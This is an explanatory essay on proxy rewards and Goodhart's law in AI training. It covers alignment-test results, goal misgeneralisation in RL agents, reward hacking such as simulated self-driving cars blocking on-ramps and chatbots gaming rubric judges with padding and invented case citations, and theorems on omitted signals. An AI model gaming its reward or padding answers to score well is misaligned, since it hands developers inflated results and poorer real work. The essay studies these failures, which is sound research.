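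Another dataset, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, looked quite different from the test. It matched the best results from dilemmas similar to the test with about 1/28 as much text, and it did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The lesson may have carried over because a rule about refusing in one kind of scenario would not fit these conversations. The quality of the responses also mattered. When Claude did not rewrite them to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

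Kutasov and colleagues think the model falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AI, where safety training gives too little guidance. In one test, bad behaviour was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AIs reduced bad behaviour, even though the stories did not cover the tested dilemmas.

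OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a reason for caution about such stories. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on documents about AIs behaving badly, then trained both in reasoning. The first copy did better on questions close to the documents, as expected. On realistic tasks in which the models acted as agents, both copies scored about the same on average as a model trained on no such documents. OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic's and left out safety training, so the two results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's shows that good behaviour near the training examples may not extend much further.

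### Does the agent have a goal?

One objection is that none of this behaviour shows that the agents have goals. An agent that has learned to press "right" in a platform game may have only a habit, and a habit would explain the result with the passable wall just as well. Shah and colleagues partly accept this. They count a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or wants anything.

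The habit explanation is weaker for mazes, because each maze needs a different route and no fixed sequence of moves would work. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner in new mazes even after they had moved the cheese. Brown and Young's agents also had fairly consistent preferences. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which of two objects the agent would reach first in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

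Other evidence comes from changing a network directly. *can we change the goals of a toy rl agent* found small sets of a network's parameters that determine which rewards the agent pursues. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* redirected a maze agent to a different target by adding the same amount to every activation in one channel (a group of related internal values). But the network used the same channels for different targets, so a channel that can redirect an agent does not necessarily represent one particular goal.

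## How selection and optimisation separate the signals

In CoinRun, the two goals stopped coinciding because researchers moved the coin. Selecting the highest-scoring options can alone separate signals, even when nobody changes the test, because the signals are correlated differently among the selected options than in the original pool.

### Selection from a fixed pool

Suppose a chatbot writes a large pool of answers and we keep the 1% with the highest sum of truthfulness and instruction-following, s = z₁ + z₂. As before, the variance across the whole pool is 2(1 + ρ) for the sum and 2(1 − ρ) for the difference, z₂ − z₁. If the signals follow a bell curve, the sum and the difference are independent, so selecting on the sum doesn't change the spread of the difference. But the sums of the answers we keep lie in a narrow range just above the cut-off.

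Let k be the variance of the surviving sums as a share of the original variance. For a bell curve cut off at t standard deviations, k = 1 + tm − m², where m is the survivors' average, also in standard deviations. For the top 1%, t is 2.33 and m is 2.67, which makes k about 0.097. The correlation between two signals with equal variances is the variance of their sum minus the variance of their difference, divided by the total of the two. Among the survivors it is therefore

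ρ′ = (k(1 + ρ) − (1 − ρ)) / (k(1 + ρ) + (1 − ρ)).

| Correlation in the whole pool | Top half | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.66 |
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.90 |

The surviving answers have nearly equal sums of the two signals, so an answer higher on one is usually lower on the other. Dawes described the same pattern in the grades and test scores of admitted students.

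Best-of-n sampling chooses among high-scoring answers. At a correlation of 0.6, the two signals rank about 30% of all pairs of answers in opposite orders. If a chatbot writes 1,000 answers, that share rises to roughly 70% among the ten with the highest sums of the two signals. A developer who tests a proxy on random pairs will therefore learn little about how it chooses between the top answers.

A wrong choice lowers the true score less than these correlations suggest, because all the finalists are good answers. If we pick the best of 1,000 with the true objective, the winner's true score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If we pick with the swapped-weights proxy, the average is 3.24 × c, where c is the correlation between proxy and true scores in the whole pool. This is 3.16 at ρ = 0.9, 2.86 at ρ = 0.6 and 1.94 at ρ = 0.

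Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a general version of this result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the proxy as the goal plus an error, where the goal and the error each follow a bell curve, and keep only options whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off. As the cut-off rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining options falls to zero, but the average value of the goal rises without limit. They call this case benign. In the running example at ρ = 0.6, the proxy's correlation with the true score falls from 0.88 in the whole pool to 0.50 among the top 1% by proxy score.

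Their theorem assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation between goal and proxy. If that correlation is negative, selecting on the proxy makes answers worse from the start. At ρ = −0.9, the answer that the swapped-weights proxy scores highest out of 1,000 is on average 2.1 standard deviations worse than a random one.

### When the tails come apart

The option that is most extreme on one signal is seldom the most extreme on another, even if the two are well correlated. This is often described as "the tails come apart". At ρ = 0.6, about 19% of the answers in the top 1% for truthfulness are also in the top 1% for instruction-following. The overlap is about 5% for the top 0.01%, and between 1% and 2% for the top one in a million. If the signals are jointly normal, the overlap tends to zero as the cutoff gets stricter for any correlation below 1,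 though more slowly when the correlation is higher.

Two correlated signals can still share most of their top scorers, even at the extremes. Suppose each signal is the sum of a shared part and a leftover of its own, and only the shared part occasionally takes enormous values. An extreme score on either signal is then almost certainly due to the shared part, which also raises the other signal, so the overlap between top scorers tends to 100%. The top scorers can also stay the same when success on one signal helps to produce success on the next. A scientist with many citations wins more grants, hires more people and publishes more papers, so the same few names may top several lists.

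We can't tell which case we are in from an ordinary correlation, because both can produce a value of 0.6 across the whole pool. We would have to look at the extreme options, and a typical sample contains few of those.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The benign result also depends on the shape of the proxy's errors. Errors have a heavy tail if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the size of the error grows. Errors that follow a bell curve have light tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy that equals the true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the average true value without limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, the average true value eventually falls back to where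 it was before selection.

When a proxy score is the sum of an answer's quality and an error, and both are light-tailed, a very high score usually means that both are fairly large. If the error is heavy-tailed, an enormous score most likely comes from one enormous error, so it gives almost no information about the answer's quality.

Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although it is only as bad as picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form in which large errors occur mainly where the goal has a low value, so selecting for the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in this example when the error's tail is lighter,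 the reverse of what one would expect if error and goal were independent, so the link between them matters as much as the tail.

Kwa and colleagues make a similar point with a proxy that is right on average for every true value. True values follow a standard bell curve. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the mean, and is zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large positive errors. As the proxy score rises, the average true value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Their conclusion still holds that light-tailed errors that average zero for every true value do not guarantee that selection keeps helping.

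They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked roughly like a bell curve. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found none high enough to matter, given how unlikely the chatbot was to write them. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and a sample of this size can't rule out a very rare, very large error.

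The damage from a rare, bounded error depends on how many answers are sampled. Suppose true scores and ordinary errors are independent and each follow a standard bell curve, but one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that adds ten points to its proxy score without changing its true score. The table gives the average true score of the answer with the highest proxy score.

| Answers sampled (n) | Average true score of the winner |
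|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1.8 |

With 100 answers, usually none is flawed. With 3,000, about three are, and one of them nearly always wins, so selection can only find the best of those three. With 100,000, there are about a hundred, enough for selection among them to work again. If the flaw also spoiled the answer, this recovery could require far too many answers to be useful.

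Imperfect proxies need not all follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues derived in 2025 for selection among sampled answers: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It also notes that a proxy does no harm if it is wrong by the same amount on every answer, because the ranking is unchanged.

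Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers therefore need a limit on optimisation. The claim about the turning point is well supported, because locating it requires knowing the errors on answers nobody has rated. The theorems give less support to the claim that harm is the default. They show that harm is possible under some combinations of error and goal and impossible under others, but not which combination is typical.

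### Training creates new options

Selection from a fixed pool can only return an answer that the original chatbot might have written, but training can make the chatbot write answers that the original almost never would have. The old correlations contain no information about those answers.

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward only on the behaviour of a base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. After training on the proxy, the self-driving cars block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely and average speed rises, while the cars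 stuck on the ramps have arbitrarily long commutes.

They ran the same test in four other settings. One is a chatbot, where a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In the tomato-watering game, the proxy also rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. In each setting, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the true reward. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

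| Setting | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Epidemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 |

The optimised policies mostly reached situations that the base policy almost never entered. In the insulin simulation, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, and the trained policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy. These small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range.

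Comparing a policy with a base policy gives a definite threshold for hacking, but the result then depends on the starting point. By this definition, a policy that improves a great deal and then loses most of the improvement is not hacking, while one that starts out better and ends at the same level is.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

To see when the true reward starts to fall, suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's proxy reward and β is the strength of optimisation. This is an idealised form of training with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. As β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true rewards across the answers the chatbot gives at that β. The average true reward therefore rises while this covariance is positive and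 starts to fall once it becomes negative.

A correlation measured before training shows only whether the true reward will rise or fall at first. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a similar argument to judge proxies without running the training, and warns that the correlation between raw rewards can mislead if one reward systematically favours certain groups of answers. If both rewards follow a bell curve, their covariance stays constant throughout this kind of training and the true reward never starts to fall. A peak therefore requires some deviation from the bell-curve case, such as a limit on what the chatbot can achieve.

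In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the peak through such limits. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable points form a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases. If the true and proxy directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy direction also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a side of the solid, it can only slide along that side, which may lower the true reward.

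We can see this in the running example, with truthfulness and instruction-following as the two coordinates. Both are at least 0, and their sum is at most 1. The true weights are still ¼ and ¾, and the proxy swaps them.

| Stage | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reaches the limit | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
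| Slides to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both signals improve up to the limit. Beyond it, each gain in truthfulness brings an equal loss in instruction-following, as on the straight Pareto frontier, and the wrong tradeoff takes effect. The final policy is overoptimised, but it is not reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because its true score of 0.25 is still above the starting score of 0.20. If instruction-following had started at 0.30, the initial true score would have been 0.275 and the same end point would count as hacking.

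The direction of the limit also matters. If truthfulness could not exceed 0.5 but instruction-following were still unrestricted, the policy would move towards better instruction-following, and both scores would keep rising. The policy may also meet several limits in turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, along the path of steepest ascent, proxy reward rises more slowly after each limit, and the risk that the next stretch will lower the true reward grows.

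They tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real projects.

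Commenting on a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that the central problem is generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is close to the true objective everywhere, optimising it gives a nearly optimal result. In the well-known failures, the proxy is close only under ordinary conditions. For example, when Soviet factories were rewarded for the number of nails they produced, they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

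One of the paper's authors largely agreed. The paper's angle between two rewards treats all situations and actions alike, whereas people usually judge a proxy on behaviour they have seen. Two rewards can therefore look close on that behaviour and be far apart by the paper's measure. The geometry still explains how the path bends once we know the true angle, but it does not help a developer find that angle from past behaviour, which may cover only a small part of the achievable shape.

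### Measured overoptimisation

Pan and colleagues (2022) provided early evidence that stronger optimisation makes a bad proxy a worse guide to the true objective. In their simulations, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell. The fall was smaller for larger proxies and for those trained on more data.

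They plotted the gold score against the KL divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n sampling, it is usually calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for n = 100. The gold score initially rose in proportion to the square root of this divergence, then fell. Bell curves would produce the same rise, because the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly like √(2 log n), but not the fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in these proxies depended on the true reward, so that the answers with the largest errors also tended to be bad.

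Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far the gold score can rise with a given amount of preference data. In their model, answers have independent bell-curve rewards with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random share p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original policy cannot exceed

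σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Beyond a certain point, more optimisation does not help without more comparisons, and gains grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Each further gain therefore requires many more comparisons than the last.

They checked this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 answers and found the n at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest average gold score. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the predicted formula explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0%, though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Either way, the peak rose very slowly with more data. All the preferences came from a model, and human preferences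 may be less orderly.

Overoptimisation also occurs when the proxy is an explicit checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini judging whether each answer met a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a different set of medical questions.

Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Over the last 200 steps, the reward on the training questions averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science.

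Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's curve up or down but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might change as the answers do. The answers also became more uniform and template-like late in training, which supports their interpretation. Because the test questions came from other datasets, part of the fall in the stronger judge's score could be due to the model specialising too much in its training questions, but that wouldn't explain why the weaker judge's score kept rising on the same answers.

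A proxy can diverge from its target early in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores. Each update with new expert scores corrected the proxy, but training overoptimised the corrected version within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more resistant to overoptimisation.

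### A proxy that did not track the goal to begin with

A rising proxy and a flat true reward do not by themselves show that a correlation broke down. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. This reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. During training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

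The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model answered 90% of 320 test questions in the required format and got 50% of all questions right, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it answered only 10.9% in that format and got 7.2% right, for an average of about 0.04. The average fell only slightly despite this large change in behaviour because the model gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones.

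Sahoo and Shenk interpret this as the model learning not to commit itself, but they also offer a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, and the software cut off every answer at 256 tokens, although the reward kept increasing for lengths beyond that limit. Answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many were probably cut off before the verdict. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, compared with 55.6% before training, but on a smaller test set it was right on one of five.

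The proxy apparently never correlated well with the true reward. Their running correlation stayed around zero throughout training. Before training, a related score that mostly measures length was slightly lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, this reward was therefore never a proxy for correctness. The experiment shows what happens when training ignores correctness and rewards length under a length limit, so it is poor evidence about signals that correlate at first and diverge later.

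### Raising a signal without its usual cause

The British authorities in India are said to have offered a reward for dead snakes, and people responded by breeding snakes. The number of dead snakes had been a reasonable sign of progress because people got them by killing wild snakes. Breeders could increase that number without killing any wild ones.

This differs from selecting the best of a fixed pool, where the signals still arise in the usual way and only their correlation among the selected answers changes. A developer worried about selection can have people rate the top-scoring answers in the existing pool. It also differs from the insulin simulation, where the cost of insulin meant the same thing throughout, but small savings led to glucose levels that the base policy had hardly ever produced. To find that problem, a developer needs true scores for the new situations.

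Even an exactly known correlation is misleading when a chatbot raises a signal in a new way. Suppose length correlates at 0.8 with instruction-following because a complete answer to a detailed request takes more words. Among ordinary answers, one that is a standard deviation longer follows instructions 0.8 standard deviations better on average. But if the chatbot adds a standard deviation of padding to an existing answer, instruction-following does not improve at all, because the extra words do not make the answer more complete.

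Citations in the legal experiment changed in a similar way, rising about tenfold from an average of 0.06 per answer to 0.61. In a human lawyer's brief, a citation usually means that someone has looked up a case. On the smaller test set, a program found twelve case names in the trained model's answers, five of which were *Boxx v. Long*. All twelve passed an automatic format check. Some of the other seven may be shortened names of real cases, so identifying the invented ones would require searching a case database.

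The same behaviour can both create a new situation and raise the proxy by a new route. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the base policy's data contained almost no examples of it. Speed had been a good proxy because faster traffic normally gets everyone to their destination sooner, but blocking the ramp raises average speed by keeping cars off the highway.

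## When a proxy that leaves something out becomes harmful

In the traffic simulation, the proxy included speed but not commute time, and optimising it gave some drivers arbitrarily long commutes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out when such an omission must eventually do harm.

### Why omitted signals fall to their minimum

Their model describes the world as a list of signals that people care about, some of which may be hard to measure. It makes four assumptions:

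- The true score rises whenever one signal rises and the others stay the same.
- All the signals draw on one limited budget, so raising any of them uses up resources.
- Each signal has a lower bound.
- The proxy counts only some of the signals and rises with each of those.

A machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the available resources allow. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted signal is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a signal that the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

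Neth points out that this argument holds even if people don't value what the proxy counts. If people care about only one signal and the proxy counts only another, the one people care about still ends at its minimum. This happens however well the two were correlated at the start, because competition for the same resources is enough to break the correlation.

Neth gives an example with two signals, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either signal uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The true score is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. The table shows one possible path starting at (3, 3).

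| Stage | Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Trading beauty for happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Trading further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true score rises while there are spare resources and falls once increasing happiness further requires reducing beauty. The best state within the budget has both signals at 3.32 and a true score of 6.64.

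### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example is modest because beauty cannot fall below 0. If it could fall to −5, the machine would end with happiness at 4.32 and a true score of −0.68. If it could fall to −100, the true score would end near −96. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32, because that level uses the whole budget, so the later reductions in beauty add almost no happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition, which Neth calls Compactness, for this kind of unlimited loss. Compactness concerns the set of states that stay within the budget and have a true score of at least u, ignoring the lower bounds on the signals. It holds if, for every u, this set includes its own boundary and every signal in it is bounded above and below. Then, for any u, optimizing a proxy that omits a signal eventually pushes the true score below u, provided the omitted signal's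 lower bound is low enough. If Compactness fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

The proof uses the same swap as before. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the machine can lower the omitted signal a little and raise a counted one, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. The machine must therefore end up outside the set, where the true score is below u.

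Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a signal adds less value or requires more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a signal's sensitivity as the gain in true score per unit of resources devoted to it. If every signal's sensitivity falls towards zero as the signal rises, Compactness follows under some further technical conditions.

One example of the theorem is a system that recommends content, where the true score is the sum of four signals: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Optimizing a proxy that adds up only the first two signals gives 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a true score of 14.1 out of a possible 20. A site that started at 18 would end up worse off. But this example cannot show an unlimited loss, because negative amounts also have positive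 squares and count toward the limit of 100. Pushing diversity below zero would leave less for ad revenue, so the system would stop at zero.

### Neth's two objections

Neth first objects that Compactness does not guarantee harm. Compactness still holds if the machine starts at (2, 2) instead of (3, 3), but the true score rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty reaches its lower bound before the losses outweigh the gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the bound must be low enough, but the theorem gives no reason to think that real bounds are that low.

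The second objection is that Compactness rules out any true objective with a worst possible score. Suppose the true score can never be below 0. Then every state within the budget scores at least 0, including states in which beauty is minus a million, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. Proxies can still fail in such cases. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that maps every score to a value between 0 and 1. This does not change the order of the states, so the machine still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, but the true score now falls only from 0.998 to 0.986.

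Neth proposes two replacement conditions that depend only on which states are better than others:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true score, at least one omitted signal is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best state, because it pushes every omitted signal to its minimum.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted signal is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that signal at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

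Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but not the other way round. In the example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the machine starts, because the best state has beauty at 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty scores more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Omitting a signal can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, happiness uses eight times as much of the budget, so the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the true score is x + 2y. The best state has no happiness and 3.58 units of beauty. Maximizing a proxy that counts only beauty gives the same state. This example satisfies Compactness but not Minimal Balance.

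Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion, since it is the condition that the kind of state the machine will produce is worse than the present one. It is still useful because people may be able to judge whether it holds without a formula for the true score. For example, a university department may not know how to weigh the number of its papers against their significance, but it may still be sure that no number of insignificant papers would be better than what it publishes now.

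Neither condition gives the size of the loss, so Neth defines two measures of it. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible true score minus the score the proxy leads to, which is 2.40 in the happiness example. Finding and maximising the true objective is worthwhile if the resources required are worth less than that. Actual proxy loss is the starting score minus the final score, which is 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

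### Omitted signals and wrong weights

Neth's model does not cover a proxy that includes every signal but weights them wrongly, such as an unweighted sum used because nobody knows the true weights. To compare this error with leaving a signal out, we return to truthfulness, z₁, and instruction-following, z₂, with true weights of ¼ and ¾. Both signals start at 0, and we try a straight budget, z₁ + z₂ ≤ 5, and Neth's curved one. Each cell gives the state with the highest proxy score, then that state's true score.

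| Proxy weights | Straight budget | Curved budget |
|---|---|---|
| True weights (¼, ¾) | (0, 5): 3.75 | (2.32, 3.91): 3.51 |
| Equal (½, ½) | all efficient states tie: 1.25 to 3.75 | (3.32, 3.32): 3.32 |
| Swapped (¾, ¼) | (5, 0): 1.25 | (3.91, 2.32): 2.72 |
| Instruction-following omitted (1, 0) | (5, 0): 1.25 | (4.25, 0): 1.06 |
| Truthfulness omitted (0, 1) | (0, 5): 3.75 | (0, 4.25): 3.19 |

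With the straight budget, swapping the weights does exactly as much damage as omitting instruction-following, because any proxy with unequal weights puts all resources into the signal it weights more, as on McClelland's straight frontier. Omitting truthfulness does no damage, because the true objective also puts no resources into truthfulness.

With the curved budget, wrong weights do much less damage than omitting the more important signal. As instruction-following falls, regaining a unit of it requires giving up less truthfulness, so the swapped-weights proxy stops lowering it at 2.32. At the corner where instruction-following reaches its lower bound of 0, giving up a little truthfulness would raise it by 19 times as much. A proxy therefore pushes instruction-following to its minimum only if it weights truthfulness at least 19 times as heavily as instruction-following. If the lower bound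 were −5, it would have to weight truthfulness at least 639 times as heavily. With no lower bound, the swapped-weights proxy would still stop at 2.32, while the proxy that omits instruction-following would keep lowering it indefinitely.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the general rule for a machine that divides a fixed amount of effort between signals with diminishing returns. If the return on the first bit of effort is unlimited, as on the quarter-circle frontier, any positive weight keeps a signal above its minimum. If that return is finite, as with Neth's budget, a signal whose weight is too small gets no effort.

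In Wang and Huang's model, the machine has also partly absorbed the true objective, so it acts on a mixture of the proxy and the true weights. It therefore puts less effort into omitted signals than it should, but not necessarily none. With Neth's budget and a proxy that omits instruction-following, the machine would stop following instructions only if the proxy made up at least 93% of the mixture. Wang and Huang take the basic idea from a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

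A proxy can do badly even if it includes every signal. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) let the proxy be any continuous formula that rises with each signal, not just a weighted sum. They prove that if the range of possible states is bounded, the worst such proxy leads to the state on the Pareto frontier with the lowest true score. With Neth's budget, that state is the corner with no instruction-following, so a proxy with every signal can do as badly as one that omits some. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet one such formula leads it to sacrifice satisfaction completely. The theorem shows only that such a formula exists, not that training is likely to produce it.

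A complete list of attributes guarantees that optimisation ends on the frontier. If truthfulness and instruction-following could each reach 5 without limiting the other, any proxy with positive weights on both would lead to (5, 5). A proxy that omitted instruction-following would give (5, 0) the same score as (5, 5).

### Omissions in checklists for chatbots

Chatbot developers make both errors when they use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, as the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions this way. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and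 conciseness by 2.91. In the rubrics they analysed, about 90% of the weight was for including something and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out, so some of the qualities that declined had a small weight rather than none.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, tried to separate the two errors. They sorted the criteria for general chat into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. During training, the total rubric score rose while the scores for conciseness steadily fell. Some groups had far more weight than others, and each prompt's rubric covered two to five of the groups.

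To correct the imbalance, they standardised the score for each group and gave every group equal weight. On a separate chat benchmark, this raised the average score over the last third of training from 67.4 to 72.5. On medical questions, where the original weights were more even, the score rose less, from 53.8 to 55.7. For groups the rubric leaves out, they added the score of a reward model trained on human preferences, after removing the part the rubric already explained. This can help only with qualities the reward model has learned to detect.

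### Changing the proxy in time

The theorems about omission describe the end state but not how quickly optimisation reaches it. In the happiness example, the world remains better than at the start until beauty falls below 2, so a machine that stopped before then would have done some good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that limiting an AI system's capabilities by the right amount can turn a catastrophic result into a valuable one.

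Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy before the decline. At each step, a person chooses the signals with the highest sensitivity and has the machine optimise only those. In the second row of the happiness table, giving up a little happiness yields 1.5 times as much beauty. If the person switches the proxy to beauty there, the true score rises until both signals reach 3.32. The sensitivities are then equal, and the person has to stop the machine.

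The guarantee holds only if the steps are small and the machine wastes nothing, meaning that it lowers an omitted signal only to raise a counted one. If the machine might waste resources, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. In a stronger version of the proposal, the proxy counts the most sensitive and the least sensitive signals, and the machine keeps all the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state, provided that extra units of each signal never become more valuable or take fewer resources to produce.

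Neth objects that people use a proxy because they can't make certain measurements, and this plan requires those measurements. Any signal may have to be added to the proxy, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know how each signal affects the true score to calculate sensitivities. The stronger version requires the machine to hold signals constant even if nobody can measure them.

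The objection is decisive for signals that nobody can measure, but weaker for signals that are only hard to measure, because a developer could check those now and then without including them in every reward. Neth suggests stopping when the true score starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy, which requires less information. But people may notice the decline late, or something other than the machine may have caused it.

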